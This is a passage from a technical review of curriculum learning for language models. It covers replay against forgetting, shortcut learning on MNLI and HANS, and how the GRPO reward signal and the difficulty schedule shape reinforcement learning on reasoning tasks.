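The first 1% of replay data removed more than two thirds of the loss. Replaying the model's own answers worked even better, but only when those answers were good. With low-scoring answers, 10% replay left a loss of 3.47 points. The exact figures may be unreliable, because with 1% replay the scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B differ by exactly 0.40 points on six of the eight tasks, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two separately trained models.

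*SuRe* (2025) found a threshold at a higher level of replay. With one randomly chosen old example for every two, four or eight new ones, final accuracy stayed between 70.3% and 71.0%. With one for every sixteen, accuracy fell to 66.3%. With a second way of updating the stored examples, accuracy declined more steadily, from 73.4% to 66.6%, so the threshold may be specific to the first method.

These shares may not carry over to difficulty levels, which are more alike than stance detection and Python. When Yang and colleagues replayed 100 random examples from the previous level, roughly 5% of a stage, forgetting increased in seven of nine settings. In a follow-up, they repeated the replayed examples until there were as many as new ones. Drawing the replayed examples from all earlier levels, not just the previous one, then cut forgetting by about a third. This also meant more distinct examples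 and less repetition, so the wider range of levels may not explain the whole reduction.

The learning rate also affects how much replay is needed. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 579 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, about eight times each. A second model was trained on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both solved about 95% of test problems. Sheikh then trained both further on everyday instructions. After 60 updates at the original learning rate, the first model had lost 13.1 points more than the second. After 20 updates at three times that rate, it had lost 36.2 points more. The learning rate summed over all updates was the same in both cases, so the first-order formula would predict roughly equal damage. When replay made up 6.25% of each batch, the extra loss fell to 1.1 points at the original rate and by 89% at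 the higher rate. When the later training instead used puzzles with bare answers, which reward skipping the reasoning, the same share of replay cut the loss by only 46%.

In the same experiment, the model did not become fragile when it saw a new solution each time it returned to the same 579 problems, so the fragility came from repeating the text rather than from having few problems. A curriculum that repeats a small easy set many times and then drops it might create the same weakness, though nobody seems to have tested this with examples grouped by difficulty.

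Apparent forgetting may also be easy to reverse. After the harsher instruction training, five updates on new mathematics solutions closed 98% of the gap between Sheikh's two models. Twenty updates on reasoning with almost no mathematics worked equally well, so the model had kept the skill but stopped using it properly. If easy skills fade in the same way during a curriculum, a short mixed stage at the end might restore most of them. However, the model already had this skill before fine-tuning. In a test with a new skill, multiplication in base 7, the harsher training wiped it out regardless of how the model had learned it.

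## When easy examples teach shortcuts

A curriculum can fail because the model forgets something useful it learned from easy examples, or because it keeps something from them that it should lose. The examples a model finds easy are often ones it can get right from a surface cue, so starting with only those examples may teach it the cue instead of the rule.

Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, has a well-known cue of this kind. In MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the second sentence usually follows from the first if the two share most of their words. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where word overlap is a good guide and one where it misleads. "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor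 mentioned the manager". "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although it contains every word of that sentence. A test set called HANS contains 30,000 high-overlap pairs, some where the second sentence follows and some where it doesn't, and a model that relies on overlap alone does no better than guessing on them.

### How a cue leaves little gradient for the rule

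A logistic classifier with two inputs shows the mechanism. The first input, o, is 1 if the sentences overlap heavily and −1 otherwise. The second, r, is 1 if the grammar makes the second sentence follow and −1 otherwise, so r always matches the right answer. The classifier's score is 3ao + br, and a positive score means "follows". The weights a and b start at zero, and the factor of 3 makes overlap the easier input to learn from. The margin m is the score when the right answer is "follows" and its negative otherwise. The loss is log(1 + e^−m), and its gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m).

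Suppose o and r agree in every example of the first stage. Each update then raises a three times as much as b, and the margin is 3a + b. When the margin reaches 4, a is 1.2 and b is 0.4, so overlap contributes 3.6 of the margin and the rule only 0.4. By then, the factor that scales the gradient, 1/(1 + e^margin), has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.018. At a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier reaches this margin in just under 60 steps, but raising b from 0.4 to 0.8 would take nearly 3,000 more.

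*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one test, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures where light intensity also indicated the answer, and it failed to learn features such as whiskers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) showed that a very small change in the data can cause the effect. A network used both coordinates to separate two groups of points. After the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was enough, the network ignored the vertical one.

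Shuffled training has the same problem if the cue nearly always works. A curriculum can make it worse by keeping counterexamples out of the first stage. But a pretrained model may already have learned part of the rule, which corresponds to starting with a larger b. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), models avoided relying on a spurious cue in the fine-tuning data if the relevant token had appeared often enough in their pretraining data.

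### Breaking the shortcut or memorising the exceptions

After the easy stage, the pair about the actors and the tourists has a margin of −3.6 + 0.4 = −3.2. Its gradient is scaled by 0.96, more than 50 times the factor for an easy example, so counterexamples have a strong effect as soon as they appear in training.

The effect of the counterexamples depends on what else is in the later stage. If the classifier trains only on counterexamples, their margin reaches 4 after about 60 steps, but by then a, the weight on overlap, has fallen to −0.96 and the easy examples have a margin of −1.8. The classifier has learned the reverse shortcut, that high overlap means "doesn't follow". If half the examples are easy, a shrinks towards zero while b keeps growing, and the classifier learns the rule. If fewer than about 1.8% are counterexamples, the easy examples outweigh them at first and a keeps rising.

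A large model can also reduce the loss by memorising the particular words of each counterexample and still using the cue everywhere else. The training loss may end near zero either way, so only new counterexamples, such as those in HANS, can show whether the model learned the rule.

Of the factors that decide between the two, the number of counterexamples has the strongest support. MNLI has only 727 pairs, less than 0.2% of the data, in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but the second doesn't follow. Even so, BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 62.5% on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, while the same network without pretraining scored 49.9%. Tu and colleagues tested whether the few counterexamples made the difference by taking the pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first and removing those with the most word overlap. Once they had removed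 6.4% of the data this way, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm.

In *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, Chiang (2021) measured how long models take to stop relying on a cue. The table shows how many steps simple linear networks needed to get every case right, with shuffled data and no pretraining.

| Examples where the cue is wrong | One layer | Three layers |
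|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,680 | 302 |
| 10% | 2,664 | 242 |
| 25% | 1,420 | 179 |
| 50% (cue useless) | 306 | 106 |

The number of counterexamples required depends on the rule. QQP, a set of question pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, has 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. These were too few for the pretrained models that Tu and colleagues fine-tuned on QQP, none of which scored above 43% on PAWS, a test of such pairs. When they trained models directly on pairs of the same kind as the test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but reached only around 90% on PAWS with 11,990 pairs.

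Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on held-out MNLI data stopped improving at around epoch 5, but its accuracy on held-out counterexamples improved until around epoch 10. Because those counterexamples were new to the model, it must have been learning something general and not just memorising exceptions. A curriculum that introduces counterexamples late may not leave enough time for the model to learn from them. In *CxMP* (2026), a language model went through similar phases in ordinary training, first answering at random, then relying on cues such as the nearest noun, and later becoming more accurate.

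There is less evidence on the effect of the learning rate. *The Silent Helper* reports that stronger implicit regularisation, a side effect of gradient training that grows with the learning rate, improves accuracy on under-represented groups. If so, learning-rate decay would make a shortcut harder to unlearn late in a curriculum, but this is an inference from experiments that did not vary the order of the examples.

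More capacity could help or hurt. The larger version of BERT scored 71.4% on HANS, about 9 points more than the base version, but a larger model can memorise exceptions more easily. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a method that uses strong weight decay and early stopping to prevent such memorisation.

### Ending on the hard examples

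Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for putting hard examples last in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three epochs, then for three more on only the "forgettable" examples, which a much simpler model either never got right or got right and later got wrong. In the full data, word overlap (on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.33 for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 0.22 for the rest. Among the forgettable examples this was reversed, at 0.26 and 0.30, so pairs that go against the full-data pattern were over-represented.

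| Training | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| All data, then 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| All data, then 63,390 forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Forgettable examples only | 68.2% | 55.4% |
| All data, with examples weighted by difficulty | 83.5% | 69.2% |

Hard examples clearly helped, and they worked much better after general training than alone. It is less clear whether the order was responsible. The earlier method in the last row did almost as well by giving more weight to examples a cue can't solve, without saving them for the end, so most of the benefit may come from training more on those examples. The experiment also doesn't test starting with easy examples, because the first phase used all the data in random order.

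Part of the gain also came from correcting overconfidence. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that BERT could already tell the two kinds of HANS pairs apart before the second phase, but only with a very high threshold for answering "follows". After the extra training, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best. The extra training didn't improve results on several other difficult test sets, including one of adversarially written pairs.

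Newer methods get larger gains without a separate hard stage. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) blend the model's internal representation of an ordinary example with that of a counterexample with the same label. The counterexample makes up between zero and half of the mixture. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6% on HANS and fell by only 0.3 points on MNLI. The method also helped GPT-2 and T5. The BERT baseline is almost the same as in the earlier study, so using counterexamples throughout training seems to work at least as well as putting them last.

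A curriculum's hardest examples may be hard because they have wrong labels or unusual topics, rather than because they contradict the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* reports that a method that repeatedly gives more weight to high-loss examples tends to favour ones irrelevant to the groups the model does poorly on.

### Tests of the order itself

Few experiments on language models vary the order of the data and then measure how much the model relies on a shortcut. The closest ones fine-tuned small pretrained models to classify text.

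Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, used a Chinese dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it appeared in at least three examples and at least 80% of them had the same label. The word for "handy", for instance, was in 35 examples, 33 of them with the same label. They trained three models with the biased examples, those containing a biased word, first, last or shuffled among the rest. With biased examples first, the loss fell faster than in random order, rose slightly when training switched to the other examples and then fell again.

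This confirms that examples with a cue are easier to learn. But the comparison measured training loss, which can't show whether the order of the data changed how much the finished models relied on biased words. The loss may have risen so little because the other examples contained no biased words and so didn't contradict the cue.

*Training Dynamics for Curriculum Learning* (Christopoulou, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2022) compares finished RoBERTa models fine-tuned with four easy-to-hard curricula or in random order, with three seeds each, on unfamiliar data. It reports gains over random order of about 0.7 points on HANS and about 1.1 on a reading test with misleading sentences. On paraphrases from Twitter, one curriculum scored 81.3%, against 72.2% for random order, but the other three scored between 72.0% and 75.2%, and random-order scores varied by more than 5 points between seeds. The successful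 curriculum also drew extra examples on which the model's predictions were uncertain, so its lead may not come from the order.

At least in these tests, starting with easy examples did not make the models rely more on shortcuts. But the first stage probably contained some counterexamples to the shortcuts, because the curricula sorted examples by how well an earlier model had learned them, not by whether a cue could solve them. The curricula also returned to random order after that stage.

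A theoretical result supports starting with a balanced set instead. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed a small image network trained on data in which the true feature has strength β_c, the cue has strength β_s, and the cue matches the label in a share α of the examples. The network learns the cue first if β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1). In a first stage where the cue always matches the label, α is 1, so the network learns the cue first whenever the cue is stronger than the true feature. If the cue matches the label in only half the examples, the right-hand side is zero and the cue has no advantage.

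Their training method therefore starts with a small set in which the cue is useless, then gradually adds the remaining data at random. On average, it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 2.8% over the best earlier method. This suggests that the content of the first stage matters even when the full, unbalanced data follow. But the method requires knowing which examples contradict the cue, trains on those more often, and returns the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. That checkpoint could come from before the model had fully learned the cue.

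Whether an early stage has lasting effects seems to depend on model size. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image classifiers first on random labels, then for much longer on mostly correct ones. Small networks ended up worse than same-sized networks that had started with correct labels, while the largest were almost unaffected. Random labels are a harsher start than easy examples, since models learn nothing useful from them.

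They then trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of the run, and mostly on English for the second. At every size, these models had a higher final loss on English than models that started with English. The English-first models had also seen far more English, though Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for the models to converge. Replacing 30% of the updates throughout training with English batches reduced the gap. A curriculum could similarly include some counterexamples from the start, which should also prevent the gradient starvation in the example above.

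### Spurious patterns in generated answers

When a model writes its answers, a cue can be a feature of the answer. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted such cues in 10% or 90% of the training data. In some datasets, every affected correct answer contained a date or a particular word. In others, every affected mathematics answer was between 1 and 5, or every affected answer to a question about a document was "no answer". They trained Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters using SFT and two methods that learn from good and bad answers, DPO and KTO.

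Accuracy often fell as the pattern became more common. The largest drop on the document questions came when 90% of the answers were "no answer". Accuracy on mathematics mostly held steady or rose slightly. DPO and KTO did better than SFT on mathematics, while SFT did better on most of the document tasks. The study had no condition without planted patterns and did not vary the order of the data, so it shows only that making a spurious pattern more common does not always lower accuracy.

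SFT uses only the good answers, so the model can't learn that a date distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but it can learn to include dates. Such habits matter for curricula because easy examples often share a format, most obviously short answers. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) shows that models pick up length as a cue. When one class had short training examples and the other had long ones, fine-tuned models did worse on test examples whose length didn't match their class's training examples.

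Suppose that easy solutions take two steps and hard ones take eight. An easy first stage teaches the model to stop after the second step. In SFT this habit should be easy to break, because every hard solution continues past that point. In RLVR the model must produce a longer answer itself before it can be rewarded for one. If it stops after two steps 98% of the time, eight attempts at a problem have only a 15% chance of including a longer answer. GRPO training can also overfit to trivial tasks, so other habits from the easy stage may persist too.

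The clearest measurements are from Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with GRPO on shuffled mathematics problems, with extra weight on moderately easy ones. A second stage used harder problems, moving from easier to harder. The table shows average answer length over six benchmarks and accuracy on three of them: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) and MATH-500.

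| Point in training | Tokens per answer | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11,491 | 73.3% | 67.2% | 97.6% |
| After the easier stage | 6,270 | 60.0% | 63.6% | 95.0% |
| After the harder stage | 5,712 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 95.2% |

The easier stage nearly halved the length of the answers, and the harder stage did not restore it. Accuracy on these benchmarks fell at first and then mostly recovered. The initial drop on AIME was only four answers out of 30 problems.

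The easy problems may not be the main cause of the shorter answers. Both stages cut answers off at 16,000 tokens, and unfinished answers earned no reward. More than 15% of answers hit this limit at the start, so the reward strongly favored shorter answers whatever the difficulty of the problems. A run with the same limit and fewer easy problems would separate the two effects, but Bounhar and colleagues don't report one. Mordig and colleagues compared training orders and found that response lengths were much the same under every curriculum.

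## Reinforcement learning: missing reward signals and collapse on hard tasks

A model in RLVR learns only from its own attempts, so a problem's difficulty determines whether it provides any training signal. This is the strongest argument for easy-to-hard ordering, but it also explains how a curriculum can waste much of a training run or leave a model stuck on the easiest tasks.

### When a group of answers teaches nothing

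For each of the G answers in a group, GRPO turns the reward rᵢ (usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong) into an advantage, which sets how much more or less likely the update makes that answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of eight answers are right, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on the model, except in versions that add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

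If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of the update from a group with k right answers is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a single right answer, so one success among seven failures still produces an update two thirds as large as the maximum. The last column of the table compares the average factor over all possible groups, including all-right and all-wrong groups, where the factor is zero, with the average at p = 0.5.

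| Pass rate | Chance that eight answers are mixed | Average update, relative to a pass rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 45% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 25% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 6% |

The waste is large in practice. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with published solve rates, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. For 51.4% of the problems, the answers were all correct or all wrong.

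A curriculum can help by raising the pass rate on hard problems. At a pass rate of 1%, only about one group in 13 is usable. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to 10%, more than half of the groups become usable. Without that practice, the model may keep improving on problems it can already solve and never start learning to solve the rest, a pattern that *POPE* (2026) describes as a feedback loop.

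The same table shows that continuing to train on easy tasks is wasteful, because a pass rate of 99% is as uninformative as one of 1%. Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, measured how quickly problems become too easy. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model failed all eight attempts on 37.6% of the problems and solved 9.1% of them about three quarters of the time or more. After one pass through the training data, the share it always failed had fallen to 29.6%, and the share it usually solved had risen to 34.4%.

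However, the calculation favours problems of middling difficulty for the current model, which is not quite the same as starting with easy ones. A model that already solves half of the hard problems would learn most from those. GRPO also does some of this sorting itself when problems come in random order, because a problem produces no update while the model always fails it or always solves it. A curriculum can save the compute used to generate answers to such problems, but it may not change much else, which could be one reason Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from curricula with GRPO.

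### Four schedules on the same tasks

The most detailed comparison of schedules is by Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, which they revised in 2026. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using GRPO with eight answers per problem. The three main tasks were:

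- Blocksworld, which asks for a plan to rearrange blocks, with 1, 2, 4 or 6 steps
- Countdown, which asks the model to reach a target by combining 2, 3, 4 or 5 numbers
- MATH, using levels 1 to 4

Each task therefore had four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard. A harder fifth level served only as an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Every run had 1,600 steps, and the results are averages over three seeds.

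With the levels numbered k = 0 to 3, K = 4 levels, and t the current step out of T, the schedules set the chance of drawing each level as follows:

- **Strict** order uses one level at a time and never goes back.
- **Balanced** sampling gives every level a chance of 1/K throughout, which amounts to random order.
- **Cosine** gives level k a weight of α(K − 1 − k) + (1 − α)k, where α = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) falls from 1 to 0.
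- **Gaussian** gives level k a weight of exp(−(x − k)²/2σ²), where x = (t/T)^β · (K − 1) moves from the trivial level to the hard one. A small β moves on quickly, and a small σ concentrates on one level at a time.

The table shows the resulting shares of trivial, easy, medium and hard problems, in that order.

| Schedule | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% |
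| Cosine | 50 / 33 / 17 / 0% | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 0 / 17 / 33 / 50% |
| Gaussian, β = σ = 0.5 | 88 / 12 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 6 / 77 / 17% | 0 / 0 / 12 / 88% |

Over a whole run, the cosine schedule and balanced sampling each draw 3,200 problems from every level. They differ only in order, so comparing them isolates the effect of order better than any other comparison in the paper. The Gaussian schedule in the table also changes the proportions, drawing 1,628 trivial problems and 4,595 medium ones.

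The next table gives the final Blocksworld accuracy on the four levels, again from trivial to hard.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 24 / 0 / 1.2 / 1.0 | 1 / 6.7 / 7.1 / 1.0 |
| Balanced | 98 / 100 / 83.3 / 21.1 | 100 / 100 / 94.1 / 38.9 | 100 / 100 / 88.1 / 38.3 |
| Strict | 46 / 100 / 45.2 / 5.8 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 77.3 / 42.1 |
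| Cosine | 100 / 100 / 15.5 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 94.1 / 52.0 |
| Gaussian, best of three | 98 / 100 / 95.3 / 32.9 | 100 / 100 / 98.8 / 44.1 | 100 / 100 / 96.4 / 53.3 |
| Hard level only | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 42.2 / 86.9 / 72.4 |

When trained in strict easy-to-hard order, Llama solved every one-step plan but nothing else, and the cosine schedule failed in the same way. With balanced sampling, the same model reached 94.1% on medium problems. But for the larger Qwen model, both schedules beat balanced sampling on hard problems.

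On the other tasks the ranking changes again. This table shows accuracy on the hard level only.

| Training | Countdown: Qwen 1.5B | Countdown: Llama 3B | Countdown: Qwen 3B | MATH: Qwen 1.5B | MATH: Llama 3B | MATH: Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Balanced | 18.1 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 46.3 | 22.0 | 57.4 |
| Strict | 31.5 | 11.2 | 38.7 | 46.7 | 28.0 | 57.2 |
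| Cosine | 15.8 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 47.6 | 34.3 | 58.9 |
| Gaussian, best of three | 41.0 | 46.5 | 60.7 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 58.2 |
| Hard level only | 18.1 | 9.7 | 27.7 | 38.2 | 7.5 | 58.0 |

Training in strict easy-to-hard order raised the small Qwen model's accuracy on hard Countdown problems from 18.1% to 31.5%, although the same order hurt the model on Blocksworld. On MATH, the choice of schedule made little difference to the Qwen models, which already solved a fair share of the hard problems before training.

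Parashar and colleagues recommend the Gaussian schedule, but its reported scores are the best of three settings, chosen separately for each model and task. On hard Blocksworld problems, the small Qwen model scored 32.9% with β = 0.25 and σ = 0.75, 10.5% with both at 0.5, and 2.0% with β = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the setting closest to strict order. Averaged over the three settings, the Gaussian schedule scored 15.1% for the small Qwen model, 30.5% for Llama and 30.0% for the larger Qwen, each below balanced sampling. Someone who picked a setting without seeing the test results could easily have done worse than random order.

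Some of the numbers are also uncertain. One table in the paper gives the larger Qwen model 41.7% on hard Countdown problems with balanced sampling and 60.7% with the Gaussian schedule, while another gives 23.6% and at most 43.5%. An appendix table lists the small Qwen model's cosine results in Llama's row. The Llama collapse, however, appears in both the main results table and a comparison with SFT.

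Training on the hard level alone mostly failed, as the signal calculation predicts for models that almost never solve a hard problem. But the larger Qwen model rose from 1.0% to 72.4% on hard Blocksworld problems, the highest score of any run, and reached 48.3% on eight-step plans, which it had never trained on. Llama also started at 1.0% but ended at zero. A few early successes can apparently be enough for a model to learn from, but a low starting score doesn't show whether it will have them.

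The paper's clearest evidence that the small Qwen model needed easy problems also shows that it didn't need to see them first. The researchers trained it on Blocksworld in random order and changed only which difficulty levels they included. With only medium and hard problems, it scored zero on both. Adding easy problems raised medium accuracy to 15.5%, and adding trivial ones as well raised medium accuracy to 83.3% and hard accuracy to 21.1%.

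Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the final task. In their example, three stages together need about 1.77 times as many samples as the last stage alone. The curriculum therefore uses fewer samples if skipping the easier stages would multiply the number needed for the hard task by at least 1.8. The proof takes that factor as given, so it does not show whether a curriculum would save samples on a particular task.

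### Three explanations for the failures

Parashar and colleagues name two dangers of training in strict easy-to-hard order: forgetting earlier tasks and overfitting to trivial ones. The signal calculation shows a third danger, that the model may earn no reward after a switch to a harder level and stop learning.

The small Qwen model's results are consistent with forgetting. After strict training on Countdown, it solved 57.7% of the trivial problems, against 96.1% with balanced sampling, while its accuracy on hard problems rose. It would not have improved on the harder levels if it had earned no reward after each switch. The paper reports only final scores, so accuracy on trivial problems may never have been high, but that seems unlikely because the first stage contained only trivial problems. If Relative Transfer from hard problems to trivial ones is low, training on hard problems would not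 restore the lost accuracy.

Llama's Blocksworld run looks different, because its accuracy on trivial tasks stayed at 100%. The model more plausibly learned to always stop after one move, like the model in the earlier example that stopped after two steps. All answers in each later group would then get the same reward, so nothing would correct the habit. If so, overfitting causes the failure and the missing reward signal makes it permanent. The model might instead have learned two-step plans and lost them again, but the later stages would have had to erase that skill completely while leaving the one-step skill intact.

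The cosine run had no abrupt switches, and a third of its first problems needed two steps, yet Llama still scored zero on two-step problems. The learning rate also followed a cosine decay, so early problems counted for more. Assuming the rate fell to zero, two-step problems made up about 29% of training when each draw is weighted by its learning rate, compared with 25% under balanced sampling. Neither a sudden switch nor too little training on two-step problems can therefore explain the result. The main early difference from balanced sampling was that half of the problems were trivial instead of a quarter, which suggests that the collapse began with overfitting.

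GRPO limits how this can happen, because once the model gets every trivial answer right, those problems have zero advantage and can't strengthen the habit any further. The damage must occur while accuracy on them is still rising, and training on them after that only wastes time.

Some evidence also suggests that the missing reward matters. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and draws new problems to replace them. When Parashar and colleagues used it with the cosine schedule, the small Qwen model's accuracy on medium Blocksworld problems rose from 15.5% to 96.4%. The schedule was the same, so the model could evidently learn those problems once more of its batches contained a reward signal. Parashar and colleagues don't report this test for strict order.

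Learning-rate decay remains a possible cause of the weaker results on hard problems. If the four stages of the strict schedule were equally long and the rate fell to zero, hard problems received about 2.5% of the summed learning rate, compared with 25% under balanced sampling. That could have contributed to the small Qwen model's score of 5.8% on hard Blocksworld problems, although the same decay didn't prevent its gain on Countdown.

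Answers in the right format earned partial credit even when they were wrong, so a group with no correct answer could still produce an update. Dividing by s removes the scale of the rewards, so when every answer in a group is wrong and one is also badly formatted, the advantages are as large as when one answer is wrong and the rest are right. On a level that the model can't solve, GRPO may therefore make large updates that train only its formatting.

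To separate these causes, researchers would need the accuracy on every level at the end of each stage, the length of the plans and the share of mixed groups. Recording the share of mixed groups takes no extra effort, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging it from the first step.

### How far to raise the difficulty

Keeping the groups mixed still leaves open how hard the problems should be. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, from October 2026, tested this with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K. The researchers first followed 1,495 problems through an ordinary GRPO run, sampling 32 answers to each at 14 points. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. The ranking of the problems stayed fairly stable (the rank correlation between start and finish was 0.81), but only 56 of the 270 problems that began in the medium band were still there at the end.

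The paper reports that pass rates on individual problems changed a great deal, with an average gap of 28 percentage points between each problem's highest and lowest rates. Much of this could be sampling noise, since a problem with a constant pass rate of 50% would show a gap of about 30 points by chance if measured 14 times with 32 answers each. A curriculum sorted once before training gives better evidence that the scores go out of date. After 5,500 steps, the next 500 problems had an average pass rate of 56%, where the original scores implied 40%.

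The main experiment used five overlapping bands, from 5–7 correct answers out of eight in the easiest to 1–3 in the hardest. A group counted towards the update only if its number of correct answers fell in the current band. When accuracy on a separate set of problems from that band stopped improving, training returned to the best checkpoint and moved to the next band. The table shows average test accuracy over three seeds.

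| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.41% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.44% |
| Sorted once, easy to hard | 65.22% |
| Medium band throughout (3–5 correct) | 64.49% |
| Staged, up to the fourth band (2–4 correct) | 65.91% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the fifth band (1–3 correct) | 64.05% |

Moving one step past medium difficulty beat staying there by 1.0 to 2.1 points in all three runs. Moving one step further lowered the score by 1.3 to 2.2 points, also in every run. The comparison favors the three baselines in one way, because the researchers reported each baseline's best test score from any checkpoint but chose the fourth-band checkpoint without using the test set. The lead over the simple sorted curriculum is less certain, at 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 points in the three runs.

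Missing signals can't explain the drop in the hardest band, because every group that counted there was mixed by design. But the experiment doesn't show that the drop happened because the problems were too hard. In two of the three runs, accuracy on the fourth band's problems had already fallen by 9 to 12 points when training continued there past the best checkpoint, so the decline in the fifth band may come from training too long on any narrow range of difficulty. Continuing a run in the fourth band for the same number of updates and measuring test scores would help distinguish these explanations. The staged runs also discarded groups that ordinary GRPO would have used, so the methods didn't have equal training budgets.

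### Sampling near a 50% pass rate

Instead of moving through fixed stages, adaptive methods keep choosing problems that the current model solves about half the time. Koyluoglu's sampler works as follows:

1. Before training, it sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model gets right.
2. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of how varied the rewards will be, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
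3. To choose each problem, it draws a random value from every bin's estimate and takes a problem from the bin with the highest value. This rule, Thompson sampling, gives uncertain bins an occasional try.
4. After scoring the answers, it updates the bins it used and makes the others more uncertain, so that it returns to them later.

Koyluoglu compared the sampler with uniform random sampling in 168 runs, covering ten combinations of problems per step and answers per problem, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The best accuracy was 42.9% with the sampler and 41.6% with uniform sampling, up from 37.5% before training. The sampler did better in seven of the ten combinations. The separate tuning makes this stronger evidence than most, though each setting had only two seeds.

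Choosing the problems once before training gave half to two thirds of the sampler's gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from selecting useful problems, and the rest from updating the selection as the model changed. The reported savings leave out the initial sorting, which required eight attempts at each of 37,970 problems. That is about 304,000 answers, more than nine times as many as the largest training run generated. The method saves computing power only if the scores already exist or are reused across many runs.

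Other tests of targeting a 50% pass rate are less favourable. Parashar and colleagues tested an earlier adaptive method that does this. On hard Blocksworld problems, it scored lower than balanced sampling with the small Qwen model (13.8%) and Llama (35.8%), but higher with the larger Qwen model (42.5%). They argue that solving a problem half the time may not prepare a model well enough for harder ones.

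Sudalairaj and colleagues measured pass rates once, removed the easiest problems, then trained from easy to hard with more answers for harder problems. Shuffling the order reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 31.0% to 29.6%, a difference of about seven answers out of 480. When they measured pass rates again after one pass through the data and rebuilt the curriculum, accuracy fell to about 25%, while repeating the original curriculum raised it to about 32%. Their explanation is that the updated curriculum removed so many mastered problems that mostly very hard ones remained. Koyluoglu's sampler never removes a bin, which may be why updating helped there.

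They also found that including some problems the model had never solved helped. A 10% share of these in every stage gave 31.0%, compared with 28.3% when there were none and 29.2% when the share was 30%. A small share gives the model a chance to discover new solutions, but a larger one fills the batches with unanimous groups.

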